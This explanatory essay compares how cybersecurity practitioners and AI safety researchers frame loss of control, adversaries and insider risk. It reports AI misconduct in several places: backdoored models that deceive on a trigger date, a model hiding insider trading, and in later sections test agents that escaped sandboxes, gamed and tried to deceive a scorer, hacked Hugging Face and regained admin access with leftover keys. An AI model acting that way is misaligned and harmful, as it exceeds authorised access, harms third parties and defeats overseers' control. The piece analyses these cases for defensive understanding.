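# Cybersecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers on loss of control, systemic fragility and concentration of power

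## What the two fields do and what they say they share

Cybersecurity practitioners protect computers, networks and data from people who would steal, alter or disable them. AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, including harm its developers never intended, and how to prevent it. The two fields developed separately, but in the last few years they have begun to work on the same machines. People in both now say they worry that humans will lose control of AI systems, that society will depend on fragile shared technology, and that AI will concentrate power in a few hands.

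It matters whether the two fields mean the same thing by these terms, because a company that takes "loss of control" to mean a program with too many permissions will buy different safeguards from one that takes it to mean a model working against its developers.

### Computer security

Most security practitioners protect the organisation that employs them, such as a bank, a hospital or a ministry. Others work for the vendors and consultancies that sell to those organisations, or do research in universities and government agencies. The job includes keeping customer records private, keeping the payroll running, satisfying regulators and repairing the damage after a break-in. Serious incidents often involve ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key.

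Cybersecurity began as a field when people started sharing computers. In the 1960s the US military wanted to know whether users with different security clearances could safely share one, and in 1970 a task force under the engineer Willis Ware concluded that the technology of the day could not secure such a system in an open environment. Five years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles that practitioners still teach. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet, slowed or stopped thousands of machines, and within weeks the US defence research agency funded the first computer emergency response team. Crime later moved online along with commerce.

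A threat model describes what an organisation is protecting, from whom, and what that party can do. A hospital, for example, might protect patient records from a gang that can send convincing emails but cannot enter the building. The gang is the adversary, a party that searches for a system's weaknesses in order to use them, and a weakness it can use is a vulnerability. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires, so that a receptionist's stolen password opens the appointment book and nothing else. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that the failure of one is not enough to cause harm. Besides limiting access, the hospital might encrypt the records and set an alarm to go off when someone copies thousands of them at night.

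Staff who have to open a suspicious attachment do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. If the thief is the database administrator, practitioners call this an insider threat, meaning harm from someone who already has legitimate access. Hospitals can also pay people to attack them and report what they find, which is called red teaming.

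### AI safety

AI safety researchers work at the companies that build the largest models, at small nonprofits, in universities and, since 2023, in government institutes. Their central problem can arise without an attacker. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in 1960, when he wrote that if we set a machine to work and cannot interfere with it effectively, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we want. Few people worked on this for the next half-century. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, turned part of the problem into experiments that an ordinary machine-learning laboratory could run. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought funding and government involvement to the field.

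Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without completing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal or score in a way its author did not want.

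This is funny in a game, but it is more serious when an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention, can run code, send email and spend money. Oversight means the ways people observe, judge, correct and stop an AI system. Loss of control means that oversight has failed: the system acts outside human authority and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

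Few people know both cybersecurity and AI safety. Most leaders in AI safety know a great deal about AI but have little hands-on security experience, according to *AI security*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some do not notice when they reinvent existing security work.

### One practitioner's account

Harriet Farlow makes the most direct claim that the two fields share concerns. She founded Mileva Security Labs, an Australian company that sells AI security training and advice, and was previously acting technical director of the AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. In her 2026 post *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, she writes that many of the practitioners she talks to share AI safety researchers' underlying worries about loss of control, misuse by adversaries, dangerous incentives, fragile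 complex systems and unpredictable behaviour under pressure. But she says practitioners first encounter AI through their employers' problems, such as ransomware, compliance and reputational damage, and much AI safety talk sounds to them like "Terminator doom stuff".

This is one person's testimony, and she has a stake in it because her company trains security staff in AI risk and gains if the two fields belong together. The post also carries an automated rejection notice from LessWrong, the forum where many AI safety researchers publish, citing the site's rule against text that a language model wrote, co-wrote or edited. The notice does not establish that Farlow used a language model, and it has no bearing on what practitioners told her, but nobody else can check those conversations. Farlow has also said that people who finish her course tend to come away alarmed about AI safety. If so, some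 of the concern may have come from the course.

Her list of shared worries only sometimes includes concentration of power. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, she leaves it off the list and raises it separately, as a danger of gathering so much capability in a few strategically important companies. In *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, Vishwa Pandagle (2026) asked her which threats she expected next. She put lost jobs and inequality ahead of new technical attacks, and wanted the economic returns of AI spread globally "rather than concentrated". That worry about income overlaps only slightly with a worry about who can seize a government.

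Harriet Farlow's work connects her to AI safety as well as security. In *Harriet Farlow*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, she explains why she cares about "AI Existential Safety" and describes her research on hacking machine-learning models as a contribution to it.

Others in the security field give her partial support at best. In *Securing the Frontier*, Megan Stifel recalls that after ChatGPT's release, an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and national security experts warned of scenarios up to and including loss of control. She writes that many in the cybersecurity community were most concerned about the security of the AI companies and their models, and the use of AI in attack and defence. Stifel is well placed to notice the difference because she works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US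 think tank that deals with both subjects.

The trade press quotes practitioners more directly. For SecurityWeek's *AI and Cybersecurity*, Kevin Townsend interviewed dozens of practitioners, vendors and analysts, many of them executives with a product to sell. Marcel Folaron, who runs a software company, told him that agents can "drift", taking actions that technically follow their instructions but lead to outcomes nobody intended. An AI safety researcher would recognise this as specification gaming, but Folaron's remedies are those of a security practitioner: limited permissions, human approval and a record of what the agent did. Galina Kho, a strategy officer at a security firm, summed up the general view when she said that risk is "defined more by permissions than by performance". Melissa Ruzzi of AppOmni warned against granting an advanced system "too much power", by which she meant access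 rights, and her concern was a single point of failure in a company's systems.

Cybersecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers have noticed some of the same problems. The practitioners mostly picture harm to an employer, and several assume that good access governance will contain it.

### Competing meanings of "AI security"

Some of the confusion comes from the term "AI security". Farlow counts three meanings, listed in the first three rows below. 80,000 Hours treats the first and third as one area of work, adds the last two rows, and does not focus on ordinary security jobs that happen to use AI tools.

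| Meaning | What needs protection | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI systems hard to manipulate | A model in use and the data behind it | Outsiders who corrupt its training data or slip it hostile instructions |
| Using AI to attack or defend computers | Ordinary software and networks | Attackers, with or without AI of their own |
| Guarding AI companies | Model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned | Foreign states, thieves, dishonest staff |
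| Stopping subversion by misaligned AI ("AI control") | The developer's systems, and everyone who depends on them | The AI system itself |
| Verifying rules and treaties | Limits on chips and training runs | Companies and governments that might cheat |

The first row is Farlow's own trade. *AI security might be helpful for AI alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a grocery shop that charges customers by recognising their faces. A thief could fool the camera with make-up or a mask, so the shop's operator can hire an engineer to try the trick first. Flaws in AI systems are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. Farlow explains that a programmer can patch code that lets an intruder copy a database, but if a cleverly worded request gets a language model to reveal the same data, the owner may have to retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or accept the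 risk.

She objects that AI safety circles have taken up "AI security" mostly in the third sense, meaning keeping China from stealing models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that this moves protection from the technology to the firms that make it. She also writes that in 2020 AI security stood outside mainstream AI safety and was not a cause area for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supported much of the early work on AI risk. Yet the reading list in the EA Forum's *Information security* includes a June 2019 post by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser on security careers as a way to reduce global catastrophic risk. Given the different senses of "AI security", both can be right if the movement cared about information security in general well before it cared about attacks that fool a classifier.

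The meaning of "AI safety" varies too. *The case for including AI Security*, a submission by Mileva Security Labs on Australia's 2030 cyber security strategy, uses the term for explainability, proportionality and fairness, the usual concerns of corporate AI ethics. Harriet Farlow, whose company made the submission, argued on her speaker's page for a December 2025 security conference, Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow*, that AI security, "not AI safety", should be the primary concern of security professionals. If she was using the term as her company had, her remark was about matters such as fairness audits and had little to do with loss of control, although it sounds like a rejection of the other field.

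Governments have also mixed the words "safety" and "security". Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute remained interested in AI systems that escape control, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the places to work on stopping misaligned AI. The new name suggests that officials see the two subjects as overlapping, but it is weak evidence of what practitioners think, because they didn't choose it.

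### What surveys can settle

Nobody appears to have published a survey of security professionals about severe AI risk in the AI safety sense, so the claim that they share the concern rests on testimony such as Farlow's. Vendors have often polled them about AI risks to their own employers, but someone who fears a rogue superintelligence would give the same answers as someone who fears a careless chatbot. CybaVerse, a British security firm, questioned 141 professionals at a London trade show in June 2026. Elizabeth Greenberg reported that 87% agreed that advanced AI could increase their organisation's exposure to cyber risk, a claim so weak that few careful people would reject it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 92% of security leaders express concern about how the use of AI agents across the workforce affects security. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals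 cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* covers a Bitdefender survey of over 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries, in which 45% named internal AI systems and language models as a primary concern, one point ahead of cloud infrastructure.

In a much larger survey, Ananya Karanam and her colleagues at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They coded the free-text answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, alignment and control in 4.0%, concentration of power in 3.9%, existential risk in 3.4% and security in 1.2%. The survey covers neither cybersecurity practitioners nor AI safety researchers as a group, since most respondents build or study AI in general. The answers also reflect what comes to mind first, so someone who fears extinction a little and misinformation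 a lot may count only under misinformation. A poll of AI safety researchers would add little, because worry about losing control is a large part of why people enter that field.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing survey. It reports answers from 111 US national security practitioners, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Asked for the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years, respondents gave a median of 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, which shows almost no agreement, though 87% of respondents put the figure at 10% or higher. They considered the worst outcomes less likely. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10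 million people before 2050, and a majority put the probability of extinction below 1%. When ranking threats to US national security, 72% placed misuse by adversaries in the top three, and 39% placed people gradually ceding agency to AI there.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the scenario in the central question as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is much more severe than an agent temporarily escaping its limits. It also misreports the median estimate of 33% as the share of respondents who expect the scenario.

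Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited their sample through professional networks and referrals, and they warn that it may overrepresent people who already think AI is an important policy issue. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns on these same risks. Enlarging a sample through referrals does not remove its bias, although the foreword presents the sample size as a guard against bias.

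Only 16% of respondents, fewer than 20 people, named cybersecurity as a primary area of expertise. A larger group of 42 answered the optional cybersecurity part. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 57% of them expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers in the near term, and 93% favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cybersecurity risks. Those questions are about hacking, but the same 42 also took the general section, which included the question on human control, so anyone with the dataset could compare their estimates with everyone else's. The institute has invited outside researchers to propose further analysis.

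## The adversary: accident, attacker or the system itself

Older industries separate safety from security by whether anyone intended the harm. In aviation, maintenance standards guard against accidents, while passenger screening and locked cockpit doors guard against hijackers, and different people are responsible for each. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies the same division to AI. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. On this view, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, a vulnerability, and an adversary who sets out to exploit it.

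The division between accidents and attackers works well for a faulty brake or a burglar, but it is hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a system when nobody told it to.

### Noise, forgery and the dishonest user

Lin and colleagues explain their boundary with an example from communications. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the message "pay Carol £100" over a bad line. She runs it through a checksum, a public formula that reduces the message to a short number, and attaches the number. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives. If static has changed the amount to £180, his number will differ from the attached one, and he will ask Alice to resend the message. With a typical 32-bit checksum, a message completely scrambled by static would pass about once in four billion times.

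Now Eve intercepts the message. She changes £100 to £900, runs the public formula on the altered message and attaches the new number. Bob's check will pass every time she does this.

To stop Eve, Alice can replace the checksum with a message authentication code, which depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the amount, but without the key she cannot work out the code for the altered message, so Bob will reject it. Lin and colleagues want AI researchers to match their tools to the threat, as Alice does when she uses error-detecting codes against static and cryptography against Eve.

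The key is no help if Eve works in Alice's office and can read it. Cryptographers learned how much this matters from a procedure that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder (the same Schroeder who had helped draw up the list of design principles) published in 1978. It let two computers prove their identities to each other. Each side sends a random number that only the other can decrypt, and takes its return as proof. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest user, Charlie, could defeat it:

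1. Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Charlie.
2. Charlie re-encrypts her opening message for Bob, so that Bob thinks Alice is calling.
3. Bob replies with a random number that only Alice can decrypt, and Charlie passes it on to her.
4. Alice decrypts the number and returns it to Charlie, as the procedure requires.
5. Charlie hands it to Bob, who is now sure that he is talking to Alice.

The procedure is easy to repair by putting the names of the parties inside the messages, as Anderson and Needham recommend in *Programming Satan's Computer*. But according to Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the finding. His paper had assumed an intruder who controlled the network, and Lowe's attack works only if Alice opens a conversation with someone dishonest. Whether the procedure had a flaw therefore depended on whether the threat model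 included an adversary with an account on the system, which AI agents usually have.

### One failure in a million

Anderson and Needham contrast programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, with programming Satan's computer, where they go wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. If *n* requests arrive at random, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. This is about 0.1% for a thousand requests, so a tester who tries that many will probably see nothing wrong. Someone who can try ten million has a 99.995% chance of finding a failure, and may need far fewer attempts if they can use near misses to guide the search.

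Among ten million ordinary customers, about ten on average would also run into the fault. A customer who gets a strange answer ignores it or complains, while a searcher writes the input down and uses it again, on the most valuable target and at the worst time. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure which happens by accident once in a million times can work every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it.

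The two fields tend to measure success differently. People guarding against accidents try to minimize the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to meet, while people guarding against attacks try to minimize the largest loss over all the inputs an adversary could choose. Qi and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict. Training a model on attacks against it, known as adversarial training, makes the model harder to fool but can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A hospital whose scanner reads thousands of genuine X-rays for every doctored one might reasonably decide against adversarial training.

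Researchers have used similar arithmetic to forecast rare failures in language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *n* future queries will carry a risk of harmful output above some threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports an attempt to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from a sample of 100 to 1,000. In one comparison, the better of two methods had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, so its forecasts were typically off by multiples. Even a perfect forecast would assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and an attacker deliberately chooses queries that do not.

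A model could also break the assumption without an attacker. After three million random tests without a failure, a statistician could normally say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. But if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves well whenever it detects a test, that estimate applies only to its behaviour in tests.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, cite experiments in which researchers trained language models to start behaving differently on a certain date, and further training did not completely remove the deception. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiments show that it can survive further training, but not how often it would arise unprompted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) claims that no test before release can detect such an agent. This follows from the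 survey's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation. A test that the agent could not distinguish from real work might still detect it.

### A misaligned agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts overnight. The agent needs a database it isn't permitted to use. It finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, logs in, finishes the accounts and reports success. Nobody at the company or the agent's developer intended this, and no outsider was involved.

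This is a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definitions, because they list misaligned objectives among the non-malicious causes of harm. But the agent did what an intruder does. If the company treats the episode as an ordinary equipment failure, it will delete the password file without asking what the agent will try next time. The scenario became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

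Qi and colleagues draw the boundary slightly differently. They define safety as preventing harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. This distinction doesn't settle the matter either, because the agent harmed the company by defeating the company's access controls from the inside.

At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, reach nearly the opposite verdict from Lin and colleagues. They sort risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent:

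| Risk | Who is the adversary | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | Nobody | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that it needs maintenance |

They put structural risks in a separate group. These are harms that arise between several people, organisations or systems, with no single party at fault. They also warn that real cases will often mix categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

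The accounts agent would count as misaligned if it knowingly went against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. It covers models that act on a bias they have learned as a kind of instinct, models whose training has led them to believe that a harmful action is good, and models that don't try to hide what they do. These cases involve little of what people ordinarily mean by bad intent, but Shah and colleagues still use the word "adversary".

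### Intent or search

An AI system's intentions are hard to establish, and Martin and Mercer doubt that the language models they describe have any. They discuss a test in which a model traded shares on an inside tip, although it had information that management disapproved, and then hid its reasons from its manager. A person would take management's disapproval as a reason to stop, but Martin and Mercer think the model may have missed that implication while pursuing the goal of making money.

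Computer scientists often don't need to settle such questions. To make communication reliable on a noisy network, Aggarwal, Dani and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed Computing with Channel Noise*, model the noise as an adversary who knows the procedure and maliciously flips bits. The designer doesn't have to believe that real noise is malicious, and assumes the worst pattern of errors because a procedure that survives it will also survive milder ones. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004), in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, likewise start from the adversary's capabilities when designing defences.

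In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, counts both inadvertent and intentional losses under safety. She defines a hazard, which she treats as equivalent to a vulnerability, as a condition that leads to a loss in a worst-case environment. An unsecured database therefore counts as a hazard whether it is exposed to a thief, a confused trainee or an AI agent working to a deadline.

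Eve does differ from static in a way that matters to a defender, because she searches. She tries alterations, keeps the ones that work and changes her approach when Bob changes his check. A program can do this whether or not it has intentions. The accounts agent looked for another way through when it met a barrier, but the agent on the power grid did not search because it had not identified anything to get around.

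Qi and colleagues mention a grey area in which ordinary users provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Many of those users meant no serious harm, but together they were still searching, because they tried a great many inputs and repeated the ones that worked. That is enough to make average-case testing a poor guide to how the system will behave.

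A system counts as an adversary when getting past a safeguard helps it succeed and it keeps trying to do so. Search alone is too broad a criterion, because a coding agent that tries a dozen repairs for a bug is also searching, and its owner wants it to. Even under the narrower criterion, people disagree about where the search takes place. Training a model is itself a kind of search, though the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that training is not an adversary.

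Intent still matters for assigning liability and predicting damage. Courts consider it, and Qi and colleagues suggest that a company with no safeguards might be liable for harm, while a more careful company could escape liability if users had deliberately broken its safeguards. An agent that steals a password to finish the accounts may stop when the accounts balance, but one that is trying to avoid being shut down has no such stopping point. A defender can choose locks and alarms based on how well the agent searches, but needs some idea of its goal to judge what it will go after and how far it will go.

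### The agent as an insider

An AI agent with a valid password fits the idea of an insider threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should extend their insider-risk programmes to AI models. Official US definitions support this proposal because they cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an insider need not be malicious. But most existing rules refer to a person or to personnel, so a model with access to classified networks may fall outside them.

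An AI agent can have legitimate access to an organisation's systems in almost the same way as a human insider. It can also know the organisation well, though it can learn by reading the files open to it, while an employee builds up that knowledge over years. Martin and Mercer, who write about personnel security, also apply the question of outside influence to agents. An outsider can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, much as a hostile state can recruit a clerk. They consider human insiders most dangerous when a capable outside party directs them.

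Other features of the human insider do not carry over so well:

| | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Can fear dismissal, prison or disgrace | May not respond to threats at all |
| Body | Works in one place, gets tired, misses things | Can run as many copies, day and night |
| Past | Has references, debts and perhaps a criminal record | Has training records and test results, but no life history |

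The threat of prison helps deter clerks from selling customer records, so their employer doesn't need to watch them all day. It is unclear whether the prospect of retraining or shutdown would deter an AI agent in the same way, and if an agent did respond to it, the easiest response might be to hide its mistakes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts human insider threats, which depend on motivation and limited attention, with compromised or misdirected agents, which can work under valid credentials for long periods and make harmful actions look legitimate.

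An AI agent's lack of a past to check may matter less than it seems. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining, so checks at hiring would have missed many of them. A developer can also copy an agent, put the copies through the same temptation ten thousand times with small variations, and restore the original afterwards, which no employer can do with a clerk. How useful these tests are depends on whether the agent can tell it is being tested.

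Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose. A leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but the remedies differ. For people, the memo describes background checks, continuous vetting, monitoring and early conversations with staff who seem to be heading for trouble. For AI models, it proposes adversarial testing, monitoring and controls that limit the damage, but nothing comparable to those early conversations.

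Researchers have observed models blackmailing, sabotaging and trying to copy themselves in tests, but Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way in deployment. Several members of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour and so has an interest in the recommendation to test.

The comparison can also show where an AI safety argument is incomplete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how reviewers checked one such argument, for a company called RobotCorp, against British government guidance on human insiders. The argument avoided the dispute about intent by assuming that the AI was misaligned, and addressed whether monitoring and other controls would catch what it did. But the reviewers found that it had left out the possibility that the AI would influence employees,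 train a dishonest employee, or open the company's systems to an outsider. People who work on insider threats routinely look for accomplices, and that habit helped reveal the omission.

### Keeping the fields apart or joining them

The best reason for keeping the fields apart is that they need different tools and different tests of success. Lin and colleagues argue that a clear boundary helps funders, regulators and researchers match remedies to threats. Merging the fields could lead people to discard useful tools because they fail the wrong test. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. A determined forger can remove them, so they fail as a security measure, but they still help in the many cases where nobody tries. *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power* (Ivezic, 2026), published on the security site PostQuantum, divides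 the work between the fields by saying that alignment determines whether an AI wants to take power and security determines whether it can.

An AI agent that writes its company's software, reviews its access rules or maintains its servers helps determine what it can do. This makes it hard to separate research on whether the agent wants to cause harm from research on whether it can. Both groups of researchers are studying the same system, and each group's assumptions depend on the other's results.

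Treating safety and security separately also lets problems be overlooked. US regulators already had safety rules for medical devices, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity too. Qi and colleagues, who describe that episode, also searched a long technical report on one of Meta's Llama language models. They found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a discussion of AI security. A word count is crude evidence, but it fits their complaint that developers tested their models against straightforward harmful requests and gave less thought to people who would try to get around a refusal. Translation adds another difficulty because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas, so negotiators may disagree about what an agreement on "AI safety" includes.

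None of these authors wants to separate the two fields completely, and Lin and colleagues call for joint teams and a common approach to risk management. They disagree in practice about when to assign a problem to one field or the other. For AI agents, it seems wiser to do so late. A developer can first ask what the agent can reach, how hard it will search and how much harm a failure would do, and then decide whether the remedy is better training, tighter permissions or both.

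Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, which is a further reason to consider misalignment and misuse together. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think some forms of alignment could avoid this trade-off, and they recommend robustness, AI control and good governance to limit the danger. A developer that measures only how well its system follows instructions could record better alignment while making the system more dangerous in a criminal's hands.

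## Loss of control: failed containment or misaligned behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. An agent that uses a stolen password to finish a company's accounting work has exceeded its authority, but this is much less serious because the company can cancel the password.

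Security practice suggests a lower threshold, under which an owner loses control when a program exceeds its authority and the owner fails to notice or contain it. A badly written backup script can cause such a loss, which may last only a few hours.

The definition affects what counts as evidence. Programs exceed their authority often enough for practitioners to count the cases and compare the safeguards that failed. No incident has yet met the stricter definition, so AI safety researchers have to reason from experiments, smaller incidents and forecasts of what more capable systems could do. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar complained in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that safety researchers' accounts of catastrophe are vague. They described a specific danger instead, in which armed forces build autonomous cyber-weapons that can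 attack critical infrastructure. A practitioner who asks for a threat model has a similar complaint, because "AI escapes human control" doesn't specify which system does what, to whom, and with what access.

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, separates four types of event: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Going by the names, a system breaks in when it enters someone else's computers without permission, breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to hold it, and escapes fully when it keeps running somewhere its developer cannot reach. In insider infiltration, a system uses its access inside an organisation against that organisation. These events can happen separately. For example, a criminal's hacking tool breaks in without breaking out, because its owner wants it on the internet.

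### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each task, a model must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes and switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network. They used this server to exchange messages and to get out of their sandboxes.

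The two fullest accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Together the reports give this sequence:

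| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on the package server and reached the internet through it | An internal team at OpenAI saw both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alarm went off. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the server and restarted its tests |
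| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Lost their access as OpenAI stopped the tests | An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

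OpenAI took eleven days to notice, counting from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face had shut them out six days before OpenAI's alarm. Counting from the agents' first internet access in late May, which an internal team saw at about the time it happened, the delay was nearly eight weeks.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked.

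Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, about 22%. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that a higher share, 30–40% of the tasks, is impossible by the intended route. Their figure may be higher because OpenAI's scorer did not check the route, so a model could pass some of these tasks in another way.

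Within hours of setting up the message board in July, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to inspect their records and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had not included that inspection in its version. The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped its data would show how the scorer worked.

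Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, which exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated the work further. Some agents persuaded others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

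An agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The agents then ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of its systems to having administrator-level access across several. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

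Wijk and colleagues warn that their account is incomplete. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May events and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators used other AI agents to do most of the reading. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

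### How much control OpenAI lost

OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and hacked another company. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents within weeks. OpenAI's agents did not fully escape, though. They ran programs on other people's servers, but the models behind them stayed on OpenAI's machines, where staff could shut them down. Nobody has reported that the agents copied a model to computers outside OpenAI.

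Insider infiltration is harder to judge. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats betrayal of trust as what makes someone an insider, and the agents fit that description. They built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without needing to exploit any flaw. In July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But the two reports contain no evidence of a long-term plan against OpenAI. As far as they show, the agents took over its systems to pass a test.

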